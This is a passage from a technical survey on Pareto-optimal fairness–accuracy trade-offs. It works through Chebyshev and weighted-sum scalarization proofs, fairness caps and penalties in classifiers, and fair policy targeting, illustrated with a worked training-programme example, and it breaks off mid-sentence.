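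As with weighted sums, these three proofs hold for a policy class of any shape, but only if the search finds the global minimum. They also assume that a minimiser exists, which is always true for sixteen rules and for lotteries over a finite number of cells.

### Every Pareto-optimal policy has its weights

The results so far are slightly weaker than those for weighted sums with positive weights, because of the ties. The two methods differ more on the converse question of whether every Pareto-optimal policy can be found with some choice of weights.

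If π* is Pareto optimal and zᵢ < fᵢ(π*) for every i, then π* minimises the weighted Chebyshev scalarization with weights wᵢ = 1/(fᵢ(π*) − zᵢ), and every other minimiser has the same objective values.

1. All the weights are positive and finite because zᵢ is strictly below fᵢ(π*). Every weighted distance of π* is exactly 1, so S(π*) = 1.
2. Let π′ be any policy with S(π′) ≤ 1. Then (fᵢ(π′) − zᵢ)/(fᵢ(π*) − zᵢ) ≤ 1 for every i, and multiplying out gives fᵢ(π′) ≤ fᵢ(π*) for every i.
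3. Since π* is Pareto optimal, π′ can't be strictly better on any objective. So fᵢ(π′) = fᵢ(π*) for every i, and S(π′) = 1.

No policy therefore scores below 1, and only policies with the same objective values as π* score 1.

If π* is only weakly Pareto optimal, it still minimises the Chebyshev score under the same weights, though perhaps not uniquely. A policy scoring strictly below 1 would be strictly better on every objective, and no such policy exists. Together with the first theorem, this shows that, with a utopian reference point, a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the Chebyshev score for some positive weights. Dutta and Kaya quote this result from Miettinen's textbook *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* (1999).

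At step 2, a proof about weighted sums would have to separate two sets with a line, which requires convexity. This proof compares the objectives one at a time, using only subtraction and division, so it applies to sixteen rules, decision trees or any other class.

The weights that the theorem gives for each of the three Pareto-optimal rules, and the weights that produced the tie, lead to these scores:

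| Weight on loss | Weight on gap | P | Q | R | Admit nobody | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 1/0.6 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 28.5 | P |
| 1/160 | 1/0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.56 | Q |
| 1/200 | 1/0.1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.85 | R |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | R and "admit nobody" |

Which policy is best depends only on the ratio of the weight on the gap to the weight on the loss. P is best when this ratio is below about 267, Q is best from there to about 667, and R is best above 667. From 5,700 upwards, "admit nobody" ties with R.

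Helfrich and colleagues, who study these sets of winning weights in general, suggest that a solution with a large set is more robust to changes in the decision-maker's preferences. By that measure Q is reasonably robust. With two objectives, the winning weights for a policy always form an unbroken range, but with three or more they can have a more complicated shape. In one of the paper's examples, a point with objective values (3, 1, 2) minimises the score for the weights (0.24, 0.72, 0.04), tied with another point, and also for (0.24, 0.46, 0.3). For the weights exactly halfway between these, it scores 0.72, while (2, 1, 3) scores 0.59. So two settings of the weights can lead to the same policy, and a compromise between them can lead to a different one.

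The theorem holds for any number of objectives. Another of their examples has five Pareto-optimal points in three objectives: (2, 6, 8), (8, 2, 4), (4, 8, 2), (6, 4, 6) and (7, 7, 5). No weighted sum selects (7, 7, 5), because the average of the first three points, roughly (4.7, 5.3, 4.7), is better on every objective. But with the reference point at zero and weights 1/7, 1/7 and 1/5, (7, 7, 5) has the lowest Chebyshev score, 1, while the others score 1.6, 1.14, 1.14 and 1.2.

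Computing the weights 1/(fᵢ(π*) − zᵢ) requires already knowing the objective values of π*. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for every Pareto-optimal policy, and it can be used to check a proposed policy, but it doesn't help an analyst choose which weights to try. An analyst who tried only the ratios 100 and 1,000 would find P and R and miss Q, as with a weighted sum. A finer grid of ratios would find Q under Chebyshev scalarization, whereas a weighted sum would miss it on any grid.

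### Why the reference point must lie beyond the ideal point

The converse assumed that z is strictly better than π* on every objective. If z is the ideal point instead, the scalarization misses both ends of the front when lotteries are allowed, though it still works for the sixteen rules alone. The ideal point's advantage is that it needs no arbitrary margin.

Along the front with lotteries, the loss is 100 − 200U for gaps between 0 and 0.5, and the ideal point is a loss of 0 and a gap of 0. With z at that point, the score is the larger of

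w₁(100 − 200U) and w₂U

At U = 0 the first term is 100w₁ and the second is 0. Raising U slightly lowers the first term, and the second stays below it for a while, so the score falls. The policy with a gap of zero is therefore never the minimiser, whatever positive weights the programme chooses. The minimum is where the two terms are equal, at

U = 100/(200 + w₂/w₁)

A ratio of 800 gives a gap of 0.1 and a ratio of 9,800 gives 0.01, but no finite ratio gives a gap of zero. The other end, P, cannot be reached for the same reason. Its loss equals the ideal loss, so the only term that counts there is w₂U, and a slightly smaller gap always lowers it.

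Both of these endpoints are good policies, and both are proper in Geoffrion's sense under the plain gap. The only problem is that each needs a weight of 1/0.

A margin fixes this. With z back at (−20, −0.1), the two terms are w₁(120 − 200U) and w₂(U + 0.1). If w₁ = 1/120 and w₂ = 1/0.1, the zero-gap lottery is the unique minimiser, because it scores 1 and any larger gap makes the second term exceed 1. If w₁ = 1/20 and w₂ = 1/0.6, P is the unique minimiser. As w₂/w₁ rises from about 33 to 1,200, the minimiser moves along the whole front from P to the lottery.

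Wei and Niethammer define z as the infimum of each objective, which is the ideal point whenever some policy attains it, and state that positive weights can then recover any Pareto-optimal solution. The example shows that this claim is slightly too strong. How much that matters depends on the objective. A neural network may approach its lowest possible prediction error without reaching it, in which case the infimum is strictly below every policy's error. But a policy can easily reach exactly zero unfairness, for instance by giving everyone the same prediction.

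The size of the margin also affects how well a grid of weights covers the front. With z at (−20, −0.1), the ratio halfway between 33 and 1,200 gives a gap of only 0.07, so evenly spaced ratios produce policies clustered near the fair end. Dutta and Kaya advise moving the utopian point well away from the ideal point to spread the solutions. With z at (−2000, −10), ratios from about 190 to 210 cover the whole front, and the halfway ratio gives a gap of 0.24, close to the middle. But the weights are then harder to interpret, because changing them by a few per cent moves the policy a long way. In both cases, the meaning of a weight depends on the reference point, so the two should be reported together.

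### Does the converse need convexity?

In *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions*, Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023) train a single network to return a solution for any weights the user supplies. They write that convexity is needed to guarantee that the Chebyshev function can find every Pareto-optimal solution, citing page 81 of a 1985 book by Sawaragi, Nakayama and Tanino. If this were right, Chebyshev scalarization would lose its main advantage over weighted sums.

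The proof above shows that the remark isn't right for a utopian reference point. The theorem that Tran and colleagues state immediately before it, which they credit to Miettinen, has no convexity condition. The sixteen rules are separate points and so do not form a convex set, yet the weights 1/160 and 1/0.3 select Q from them.

Their choice of reference point doesn't make the claim true. They scale each objective to run from 0 to 1 and use zero as z, so z is the ideal point if, for each objective, some solution attains the minimum. Scalarization then misses some Pareto-optimal policies, but convexity has nothing to do with it. The proof of the converse requires only that z be strictly better than the policy in question on every objective, so moving z to the ideal point can lose only policies that attain the best possible value of some objective. Q isn't one of these. With weights 1/140 and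 1/0.2, it has the lowest score, 1, compared with 2.5 for P and 1.29 for R. The front with lotteries is convex, yet scalarization misses both of its ends. So with z at the ideal point, convexity is neither necessary for reaching Q nor sufficient for reaching the whole front.

The condition probably comes from scalarizations that add up distances, where it does matter. The weighted sum is the simplest of these. Adding weighted squares of the distances from z falls between the weighted sum and the Chebyshev score, because squaring gives larger shortfalls more influence. Among the sixteen rules, the sum of squares is enough to select Q. If the squared gap distance has 120,000 times the weight of the squared loss distance, Q has the lowest total at 36,400, compared with 43,600 for P and 41,200 for R.

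But a weighted sum of squares can still miss some Pareto-optimal rules. Suppose Q were worth 380 instead of 410. It would still be Pareto optimal, since R is worth only 370. For Q to beat P, the weight on the squared gap would have to be more than about 132,000 times the weight on the squared loss. For Q to beat R, it would have to be less than 48,750 times as large, so no weights select Q. The Chebyshev score still selects Q with weights of 1/190 on the loss and 1/0.3 on the gap, which give Q a score of 1, R a score of 1.05 and P a score of 2.

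Sums of higher powers reach points deeper in the non-convex parts of the Pareto frontier, and the Chebyshev score is the limit as the power grows. Sawaragi, Nakayama and Tanino prove that weighted sums of powers come arbitrarily close to every Pareto-optimal point if both the weights and the power may vary. Their theorem requires the set of attainable points, extended upwards and to the right, to be closed, but the set need not be convex.

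The mistake matters little in the paper by Tran and colleagues, because they assume convex objectives throughout. But a reader who took the remark as general could wrongly conclude that Chebyshev scalarization has no advantage for decision trees or cut-off rules.

### Searching without knowing the weights

Since the right weights depend on the policy one is looking for, Steuer and Choo's procedure of 1983 looks for the two together. Gardiner and Steuer describe how it works:

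1. Generate many sets of weights at random, and filter them down to a few that are well spread out.
2. Find the lexicographic or augmented Chebyshev solution for each set, and show the results to the decision-maker, who picks a favourite.
3. Compute the weights that put the corner exactly on the favourite, which are 1/(fᵢ − zᵢ) scaled to add up to one.
4. Draw new weights from a smaller range around these, and repeat until the decision-maker is satisfied.

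For the training programme with lotteries, a first round might use ratios of 55, 267 and 733. These give gaps of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05, with values of 540, 490 and 460. If the managers prefer the middle policy, a second round might use ratios of 200, 267 and 360, which give gaps of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15. The managers compare actual policies and never have to say what a unit of fairness is worth.

A weighted sum could not run this search, because on a straight front it selects one of the two ends or scores every point equally. The Chebyshev score is also much less sensitive to estimation error. With z and the weights fixed at the ratio of 267, estimating the loss on a low scorer as 4.1 gives a gap of 0.203, and estimating it as 3.9 gives 0.197. The same two estimates can make a weighted sum select opposite ends of the front. The corner of the Chebyshev contour meets the sloping front at a single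 point, which moves only slightly when the front tilts slightly.

An organisation with a target can skip the first rounds. If its managers hope for a loss of 120 and a gap of 0.25, which none of the sixteen rules achieves, they can put these numbers into the formula as if they were a policy's loss and gap. This gives weights of 1/140 and 1/0.35, and scores of 1.71 for P, 1.14 for Q and 1.43 for R. Because the lowest score is above 1, the target is out of reach, and Q misses it by the least on this scale.

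### Adding a little of the sum

The lexicographic method solves two optimisation problems for each set of weights, and the second must hold the score at the exact minimum from the first, which is delicate when a computer finds that minimum only approximately. The augmented version merges the two steps by minimising

S(π) + r(f₁(π) + … + f_k(π))

for a small positive number r. A minimiser is always Pareto optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have no higher score and a strictly smaller sum. In the tie between R and "admit nobody", r = 0.0001 gives totals of 1.018 and 1.055, and R wins in one step.

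Gardiner and Steuer point out that the augmented version sometimes returns a slightly different point from the lexicographic one for the same weights. The size of the difference depends on how small r is compared with the units. At the weights 1/160 and 1/0.3, Q has a score of 1 and a sum of 140.2. With r = 0.001, the totals are 2.0005 for P, 1.14 for Q and 1.43 for R, so the method correctly returns Q. With r = 0.01, they are 2.005, 2.40 and 3.05, and it returns P. Larger weights would make it return Q again, but users often scale their weights to add up to one. In that case, no weights select Q once r reaches 0.0022, so the augmented version, like the weighted sum, can't find Q.

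Rescaling the objectives before adding them avoids most of this. Helfrich and colleagues mention a modified version that gives each distance in the added term the same weight it has in the score. At Q's own weights, the totals are then 2 + 2.125r for P, 1 + 2r for Q and 1.25 + 1.58r for R, so Q now has the lowest total for any r below 0.6.

The augmented score cannot select some Pareto-optimal policies, however small r is. Under the squared gap, the zero-gap lottery was Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum with positive weights selected it. The plain Chebyshev score does select it. With weights 1/120 and 10, and z still at (−20, −0.1), the score along the front is 1 + 10U², which is lowest at U = 0. The augmented version adds r(100 − 200U + U²), and near zero the decrease of 200rU is larger than the increase of 10U². The minimum therefore moves to U = 100r/(10 + r), a gap of about 0.01 for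 r = 0.001. A heavier weight on the gap moves the minimum closer to zero, but it never reaches zero.

This happens because the augmented version returns only properly efficient policies. To see why, let π* be a minimiser with k objectives, and let w_max be its largest weight. Suppose another policy improves one objective by d and worsens the others by at most e. Its score is at most w_max × e higher than that of π*, and its sum is lower by at least d − (k − 1)e. Since π* has the lowest total,

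w_max × e ≥ r(d − (k − 1)e)

and therefore d ≤ (k − 1 + w_max/r)e. No improvement exceeds a fixed multiple of the worst deterioration, which is Geoffrion's condition. *A characterization of properly efficient solutions by an augmented Tchebycheff norm* (1985) takes its title from this connection. The reverse also holds in the sense that any given properly efficient policy is a minimiser for its own weights 1/(fᵢ − zᵢ) if r is small enough. The r it needs depends on the policy, so a single fixed r can still miss some of them.

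For a programme that has promised equal admission rates and measures unfairness by the squared gap, the lexicographic method is therefore the safer choice.

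## 2016–2021: from fairness penalties to a fairness–accuracy front

Steuer and Choo's procedure was decades old when machine-learning researchers took up fairness, but most of them began with simpler methods and the simpler problem of classification. A classifier predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The loss is then the prediction error, and unfairness is usually a gap between groups in how often the classifier predicts "yes". Researchers either capped the unfairness and minimised the error, or minimised the error plus a multiple of the unfairness.

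### Caps and penalties

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, chose the cap. They wanted classifiers that comply with the US "80% rule", under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. This ratio is not a convex function of the classifier's parameters θ, so they capped a substitute:

|(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ| ≤ c

Here zᵢ is person i's group (0 or 1), z̄ is its average, and θᵀxᵢ is the person's signed distance from the line that separates "yes" from "no". The left side is the covariance between group and distance. They trained logistic regressions on the income records of 45,222 people and the records of 41,188 bank customers. Each time they lowered c, the groups' rates moved closer together.

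They attribute the Pareto optimality of the results to convexity. Convexity helps the software find the global minimum, but the link between caps and the front doesn't depend on it. If π* is Pareto optimal and the cap is set at its unfairness, U(π*), then any policy within the cap with a lower loss would dominate π*, so π* solves the capped problem. Conversely, a solution of the capped problem is at least weakly Pareto optimal, because a policy strictly better on both objectives would also satisfy the cap and have a lower loss.

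Among the sixteen rules of the training programme, a cap on the admission gap below 0.2 selects R, a cap from 0.2 up to 0.5 selects Q, and a cap of 0.5 or more selects P. Sweeping the cap therefore traces the whole front, including the dent, provided that each cap is solved to a global minimum, the caps are spaced finely enough to catch each policy, and there is a rule for ties. Zafar and colleagues also tried the reverse, minimising unfairness subject to a limit on the loss, where ties arise easily. For example, if the programme minimises the gap while keeping value at zero or above, R and "admit nobody" tie.

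Capping the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision line does not guarantee similar acceptance rates. Suppose 40 people in group A lie 1 unit above the line and 10 lie 4 units below it, while 15 people in group B lie 7 units above and 35 lie 3 units below. Both groups have an average signed distance of zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the classifier accepts 80% of group A and 30% of group B. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) lists two such relaxations, which replace the yes-or-no decision with the raw score or with only its negative part. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) showed that models satisfying many of the relaxed constraints can still be "surprisingly unfair".

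The penalty form minimises error + λ × unfairness, which is a weighted sum. Zafar and colleagues point out that their capped problem can be rewritten this way, with a Lagrange multiplier as λ. This equivalence depends on convexity. Among the sixteen rules, for example, capping the gap at 0.2 selects Q, which no value of λ selects. Wei and Niethammer treat the two forms as one when they write that almost all methods that intervene during training are weighted sums. The forms are equivalent for Zafar's logistic regressions, but not for caps in general.

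Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, explain that a standard algorithm can fail to settle when a model isn't convex. The algorithm raises the penalty weight while the model breaks the cap and lowers it while the model is under the cap. On the sixteen rules with a cap of 0.2, any weight below 360 gives P, which breaks the cap, so the weight rises, and any weight above 360 gives R, which has no gap, so the weight falls. The search therefore swings between P and R indefinitely. *FairGBM* (2022), a paper on fair decision-tree ensembles, notes that convexity plus a regularity condition is sufficient for a stable solution, but that neural networks and the usual fairness metrics are not convex.

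Cotter and colleagues still prefer constraints to penalties, because a constraint such as "at least 80% recall in India" keeps its meaning when other goals are added, while the right penalty weight for one goal can change.

### Classifiers that draw lots

One way to stop the swinging is to keep every model produced during training and choose among them at random. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) does this for any type of classifier. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm fits a classifier to the data, with the current fairness penalties added to the loss for predicting "yes" for members of each group. The penalties then rise on whichever constraints the classifier violates. After training, a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds decides each new case.

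They write the cap as two linear constraints, one against favouring each group, and give each constraint its own penalty rate. (They measure each group's distance from the overall rate, which is half the gap when there are two groups of equal size.) This makes a large difference for the training programme with a cap of 0.2. At a penalty of 200 per unit of gap in favour of group A, P's loss is 0.5 × 200 = 100. Q's loss is 140 − 0.2 × 200 = 100, because its gap favours group B and so reduces the loss. The two tie, and following P with probability 4/7 and Q with probability 3/7 gives a gap of exactly 0.2 and a value of 490, the highest any lottery can reach at this gap.

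For organisations that don't want a randomised rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of these penalty weights and keeping single classifiers. Any weight between 200 and 500 selects Q outright, which no weight on the absolute gap can do. But a weight of 600 selects the rule that admits all of group B and nobody from group A, with a value of 10 and a gap of 1. A grid of signed weights can therefore return dominated rules, which someone has to remove afterwards.

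They tested the method on four datasets with between 7,918 and 60,420 people, varying the permitted violation from 0.001 to 0.1. On held-out data it matched or beat the three other methods, up to statistical uncertainty. One of those methods, which relabels training examples near the decision boundary, often gave classifiers that were not Pareto optimal. The grid search did nearly as well on held-out data, but it becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups it has to search three dimensions for equal selection rates and six for equalised odds (equal selection rates among people with the same true label).

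The randomised classifier is guaranteed to have nearly the lowest error the constraints allow, provided the learning algorithm finds the best classifier in every round. The implementation used logistic regression and boosted trees, and boosted trees aren't guaranteed to do so. Cotter and colleagues reduced the set of classifiers it picks from to at most one more than the number of constraints, which makes the randomised classifier easier to run.

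### Wei and Niethammer's method

Wei and Niethammer circulated their paper in 2020 and revised it in 2021; the journal version, Wei and Niethammer (2022), has the same experiments. They required a scalarization to produce solutions that are at least weakly Pareto optimal and to be able to recover every Pareto-optimal point. Weighted sums meet only the first requirement, so Wei and Niethammer trained neural networks with the Chebyshev score instead. Their claim that the work is apparently the first in the fairness literature to argue for the importance of Pareto optimality overstates its novelty, since Zafar and colleagues had already claimed Pareto optimality for their classifiers and Agarwal and colleagues had compared theirs with a Pareto frontier.

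The two objectives are the risk R, measured by cross-entropy (a smooth penalty on confident wrong predictions), and an unfairness measure U. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, they minimise

max{(1 − λ) R̃, λ Ũ}

where the tildes mark rescaled versions. To get the scale, they first train a network for accuracy alone and record the lowest and highest risk on any mini-batch (the small random samples on which a network takes its training steps). Subtracting the lowest and dividing by the range gives R̃. A second run, for fairness alone, does the same for U. Wei and Niethammer found this step crucial.

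Evenly spaced values of λ produced clumps of similar networks, so they spaced them roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The training programme with lotteries shows why this can help. Suppose the preliminary runs had seen losses from 0 to 550 and gaps from 0 to 0.5. The minimiser then has a gap of 100/(200 + 1,100λ/(1 − λ)):

| Spacing | λ | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.08, 0.03 |
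| Logarithmic | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.31, 0.15 |

The highest loss in a training run usually comes near the start, when the network still performs poorly. It makes the loss scale much wider than the range of losses on the front, so the useful weights are close to zero. A different starting point would change the scale and therefore the meaning of λ.

The full procedure repeats this for 100 random splits of the data into training and test halves. With 15 weights per split, it yields 1,500 networks. The last step plots their risk and unfairness on test data and discards every dominated network. Each network took about thirty minutes to train, so one front took about 750 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

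### What the experiments measured

The experiments used two standard fairness datasets. The first, from the news organisation ProPublica, records whether people convicted of crimes reoffended within two years, with race as the sensitive attribute. The second is the census income data, used once with gender and once with race as the sensitive attribute. The training sets held 3,086 and 15,470 people, respectively.

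During training, Wei and Niethammer measured unfairness as the average causal effect of the sensitive attribute in the "overlap population", the people whose other characteristics give little clue to their group. A member of group A gets a weight of 0.1 if a separate network rates them 90% likely to be in A, and 0.5 if it rates them 50% likely. The measure is the difference between the groups' weighted averages, calculated on the values in the main network's last layer before the output or in all intermediate layers together. On test data they also measured demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity (equalised odds restricted to people whose true label is "yes").

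The only baseline was an adversarial method, in which one network predicts the label while a second tries to guess the person's group from the prediction. These are the numbers of undominated networks, out of 1,500 in each cell, judged by risk and the causal measure:

| Method | Income (gender) | Income (race) | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
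| Adversarial | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The last-layer version kept more than three times as many networks as the adversarial method on every dataset, and its networks covered more of the range from accurate to fair. The results on the three non-causal measures tended to cluster.

The counts are weaker evidence about scalarization than they seem, because no experiment trained the same network on a weighted sum of the same two objectives, which is the comparison that motivates the paper. The adversarial method was also at a disadvantage because it was trained for fewer steps and was not trained on the causal measure used to evaluate it in the table. Its classifier took one mini-batch step in each of 200 rounds after two passes of pre-training, while the Chebyshev networks made 500 full passes through the data, which is over thirty times as many steps.

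Counting undominated points is a weak test. Q and R form a front of two points, but the single lottery for 25 places, with a value of 450 and no gap, dominates both. Each of the repeated splits also has its own test set, so a network can stay on the front because its test set was easy. The front therefore probably somewhat overstates how well the networks would do on new data.

### Exact theorems and approximate training

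Wei and Niethammer's set of weights includes 0 and 1, which guarantee only weak Pareto optimality. With λ = 1, any network that gives everyone the same score is a minimiser, however inaccurate it is. But dropping these two weights could lose the ends of the front, because the rescaling sets the reference point to the lowest values seen. Dropping 0 may do no harm at the low-risk end, since the lowest of thousands of mini-batch risks is probably below anything a network achieves on the full data, but the perfectly fair end probably does need λ = 1.

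The theorems also concern exact minimisers, which training a neural network does not produce. A weaker guarantee holds for a network whose score is within ε of the minimum. No other network in the class can be better by more than ε/wᵢ on every objective i at once, since its score would then be below the minimum. With Q's weights of 1/160 and 1/0.3 and ε = 0.1, no other network could lower the loss by more than 16 and also lower the gap by more than 0.03. A network with the same gap and a loss lower by 100 could still exist. In addition, ε is unknown for a trained network, because calculating it requires knowing the minimum.

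Mini-batches introduce another error. If the weighted risk and unfairness are 1 and 0 on one batch and 0 and 1 on the next, the larger term is 1 on each batch, so the batch scores average 1. But each term averages 0.5 over both batches, so the true score is 0.5. Training on batch scores therefore minimizes a somewhat different objective from the one in the theorem.

Wei and Niethammer report that their method often produced dominated networks, which they attribute mainly to imperfect optimisation. Many different weights also gave nearly identical networks. The theorems show that good weights exist for the exact problem, but they don't guarantee the quality of any of the 1,500 networks. The evidence for the networks is the comparison on test data.

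### Must the objectives sum to a constant?

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)*, object that Chebyshev scalarization assumes that the objectives sum to a constant, and that Wei and Niethammer do not justify this. The converse theorem does not require a constant sum, only a reference point strictly better than the chosen policy on every objective. The loss and the gap sum to 0.5 for P, 140.2 for Q and 180 for R, and each rule still has weights that select it.

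The weights 1 − λ and λ sum to a constant, which is harmless because only their ratio matters. Whether the objectives sum to a constant affects only how the policies are spaced. If the rescaled front is the straight line R̃ + Ũ = 1, the minimiser has Ũ = 1 − λ, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced policies. On other fronts, evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced policies.

They also rightly object that each run of a scalarization returns only one solution and must reach its global optimum. They note the lack of fairness benchmarks with a known front. Their method trains a small network to recognise weakly Pareto-optimal points, then filters out the dominated ones. They tested it on mathematical problems with up to 30 variables. A classifier network has far more parameters, so these tests don't settle how well the method would work on Wei and Niethammer's problem.

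### Classifiers and policies

A classifier becomes a policy once someone acts on its predictions, and the two optimisation problems are closely related. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which studies policies that encourage people to take up a treatment, uses a standard reduction to weighted classification that labels each person with the better action and weights each mistake by the value it loses. In the training programme, rejecting a high scorer loses 10 and admitting a low scorer loses 4. The weighted errors of P, Q and R are then 0, 35 × 4 = 140 and 45 × 4 = 180, which equal the policies' losses.

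Plain accuracy leaves out these weights, and this can change which policy is chosen. The programme can close the gap completely by admitting 25 low scorers from group B or by rejecting 25 high scorers from group A. Both policies make 25 mistakes, so they are equally good for a classifier trained for accuracy, but the first is worth 450 and the second 300.

Unlike decision data, a classification dataset contains the true label whatever the classifier predicts, so training a classifier needs no estimates like those behind the costs of 10 and 4. The predictions also don't change anyone's income or criminal record in the data, so classification has no counterpart to outcome fairness. Wei and Niethammer measure the effect of race on a score, not the effect of a decision on the people it concerns.

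### What came next

Recent papers still use the penalty form despite the criticism. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes gradient-based scalarization as the dominant approach to fairness in deep learning, and gives the weighted sum as its example. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, adds λ times a fairness loss to the recommendation loss. It gives the usual proof that a minimiser is Pareto optimal, then extends the guarantee to the local minimisers that gradient training finds. The extension fails because a local minimiser has the lowest sum only among similar networks, and a very different network may dominate it. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that the minimisers of weighted sums, together with their limits, cover the entire front of group losses if each group's loss is strongly convex. Neural network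 losses generally aren't.

Newer training methods aim for a chosen region of the front. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) uses a reference vector for the desired balance. It first steers the network towards that vector, then reduces both losses while keeping the network near that direction. *MESD* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to find a set of undominated models, then uses Chebyshev weights only to pick one of them. On German credit data, switching from accuracy-heavy to fairness-heavy weights cut the gap in approval rates from about 0.11 to about 0.02, with little change in how well the model ranked applicants.

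Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, again capped unfairness and varied the cap. They observed that other methods could beat some earlier fronts, which came from adjusting a trained classifier's predictions. They therefore optimise over four numbers, the rates at which a classifier correctly predicts "yes" and "no" in each of two groups. Accuracy is linear in these numbers and the fairness gaps are convex, so each cap gives a small convex problem that can be solved quickly. They also require that accuracy, overall and within each group, not exceed what ordinary training achieves. If no classifier can exceed those accuracies, the result is an upper bound on accuracy at each level of unfairness, though a network may not be able to reach it.

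## 2020–2026: choosing the fairest policy among those efficient in group welfare

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) use the welfares of two groups as the two objectives, unlike the fronts described so far, which all have unfairness as an axis. They use unfairness only to choose between policies on the front. They later published the paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

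The welfare of group s is the average gain of its members:

W_s(π) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) π(X, S) | S = s]

Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and π(X, S) is the probability that the policy treats them. In this section, a policy is efficient if no policy in the class raises one group's welfare without lowering the other's. The decision-maker discards every inefficient policy, then picks the least unfair of the rest, using a measure of unfairness they choose.

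### First do no harm

Suppose again that the figures 10 and −4 in the training programme are what trainees themselves gain or lose. The policies from earlier sections then have these average gains:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Admission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (high scorers only) | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Q (A's high scorers, all of B) | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R (everyone) | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| P plus a lottery for 25 places | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

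P is best for both groups, so it is the only efficient policy, and the method returns it whatever measure of unfairness is used. The lottery equalises admission rates but makes group B, which has the lower admission rate, worse off.

Viviano and Bradic take their principle from the Hippocratic "first do no harm". They have health and social programmes in mind, with outcomes such as health, earnings or school results. A health agency might accept worse health for the old in return for better health for the young, but it is unlikely to make both groups sicker to narrow the gap between them. The argument is weaker when the outcomes don't measure the applicants' own welfare. If 10 and −4 were the programme's revenue, and applicants valued a place for its own sake, the lottery would no longer harm anyone in group B.

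Their own example has a capacity limit. Treatment helps everyone, by τ₁ on average in group 1 and τ₀ in group 0, but the budget covers at most a share φ of the population. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' welfares. Treating nobody makes this difference zero, so no policy is fairer, but it leaves the whole budget unused. The efficient policies treat the full share φ, and unfairness is used only to choose how to divide treatment between the groups.

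For instance, suppose the groups are equally large and treatment gives each person a gain of 0.1 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. If there are places for 40% of people, treating 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 gives each group an average gain of 0.06. If there are places for 80%, filling them all with equal average gains would require treating 120% of group 1, so the fairest efficient policy treats all of group 1 and 60% of group 0, with average gains of 0.10 and 0.18. An agency could still equalise the gains at 0.10 by treating only a third of group 0, but this would leave a sixth of the places empty without making anyone better off.

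A limit of 40 trainees creates a similar choice in the training programme. The efficient policies give all 40 places to high scorers, including between 0 and 15 from group B. Every split earns 400 in total, so maximising total value does not favour 25 and 15 (a gap of 0.2) over 40 and 0 (a gap of 0.8). Viviano and Bradic's method picks 25 and 15. It doesn't choose 20 each because the five extra trainees from group B would be low scorers, and the groups' average gains would fall from 5.0 and 3.0 to 4.0 and 2.6.

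They justify the method with two assumptions that can contradict each other. The first is that the decision-maker compares policies in pairs, preferring a policy that dominates the other and, if neither dominates, the less unfair one. The second is that these preferences are transitive. Suppose X has welfares (5, 5) and unfairness 0.3, Y has (4, 4) and 0.1, and Z has (7, 2) and 0.2. The decision-maker prefers X to Y because X dominates Y, Y to Z because Y is fairer, and Z to X because Z is fairer, so the preferences form a cycle. The two-stage procedure still chooses Z, because it removes Y at the first stage and Z is fairer than X. If X were unavailable, it would choose Y, so a policy that is not chosen can change the choice between the other two.

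### Estimating the front

The estimator relies on a lemma that Viviano and Bradic credit to Negishi. It states that the efficient policies are exactly those that maximise αW₁ + (1 − α)W₀ over the class for some α strictly between 0 and 1. The method therefore uses weighted sums, but α is not a judgement about how much each group matters. The search for the least unfair policy determines it. The procedure has four steps:

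1. Fit one model of the outcome and one of the probability of treatment, and combine them into doubly robust scores. Each person's score uses models fitted on other people's records. The average scores of the people a policy treats then give the estimated welfares Ŵ₀(π) and Ŵ₁(π).
2. Take about √n equally spaced weights between 0 and 1, where n is the number of records. For each weight αⱼ, compute the highest attainable weighted welfare W̄ⱼ.
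3. Keep every policy whose weighted welfare is within λ/√n of W̄ⱼ for at least one j, where λ is a constant.
4. Among these, choose the policy with the lowest estimated unfairness.

Step 2 records only the best value, not the policies that achieve it, because there may be too many to list. A finer grid would barely improve accuracy, since the grid's error is already of order 1/√n, like the sampling error.

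The last two steps form a single mixed-integer quadratic program. A yes-or-no variable for each weight switches on the corresponding efficiency constraint, and another constraint requires at least one of these efficiency constraints to be on. Off-the-shelf software can solve such programs, but they grow quickly. With 335 records and 18 weights, turning the products of variables into linear constraints adds about 6,000 yes-or-no variables and 12,000 constraints.

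### What the guarantees cover

The main theorem bounds regret in unfairness. With probability at least 1 − 2γ, the unfairness of the estimated policy exceeds the lowest unfairness on the true front by at most

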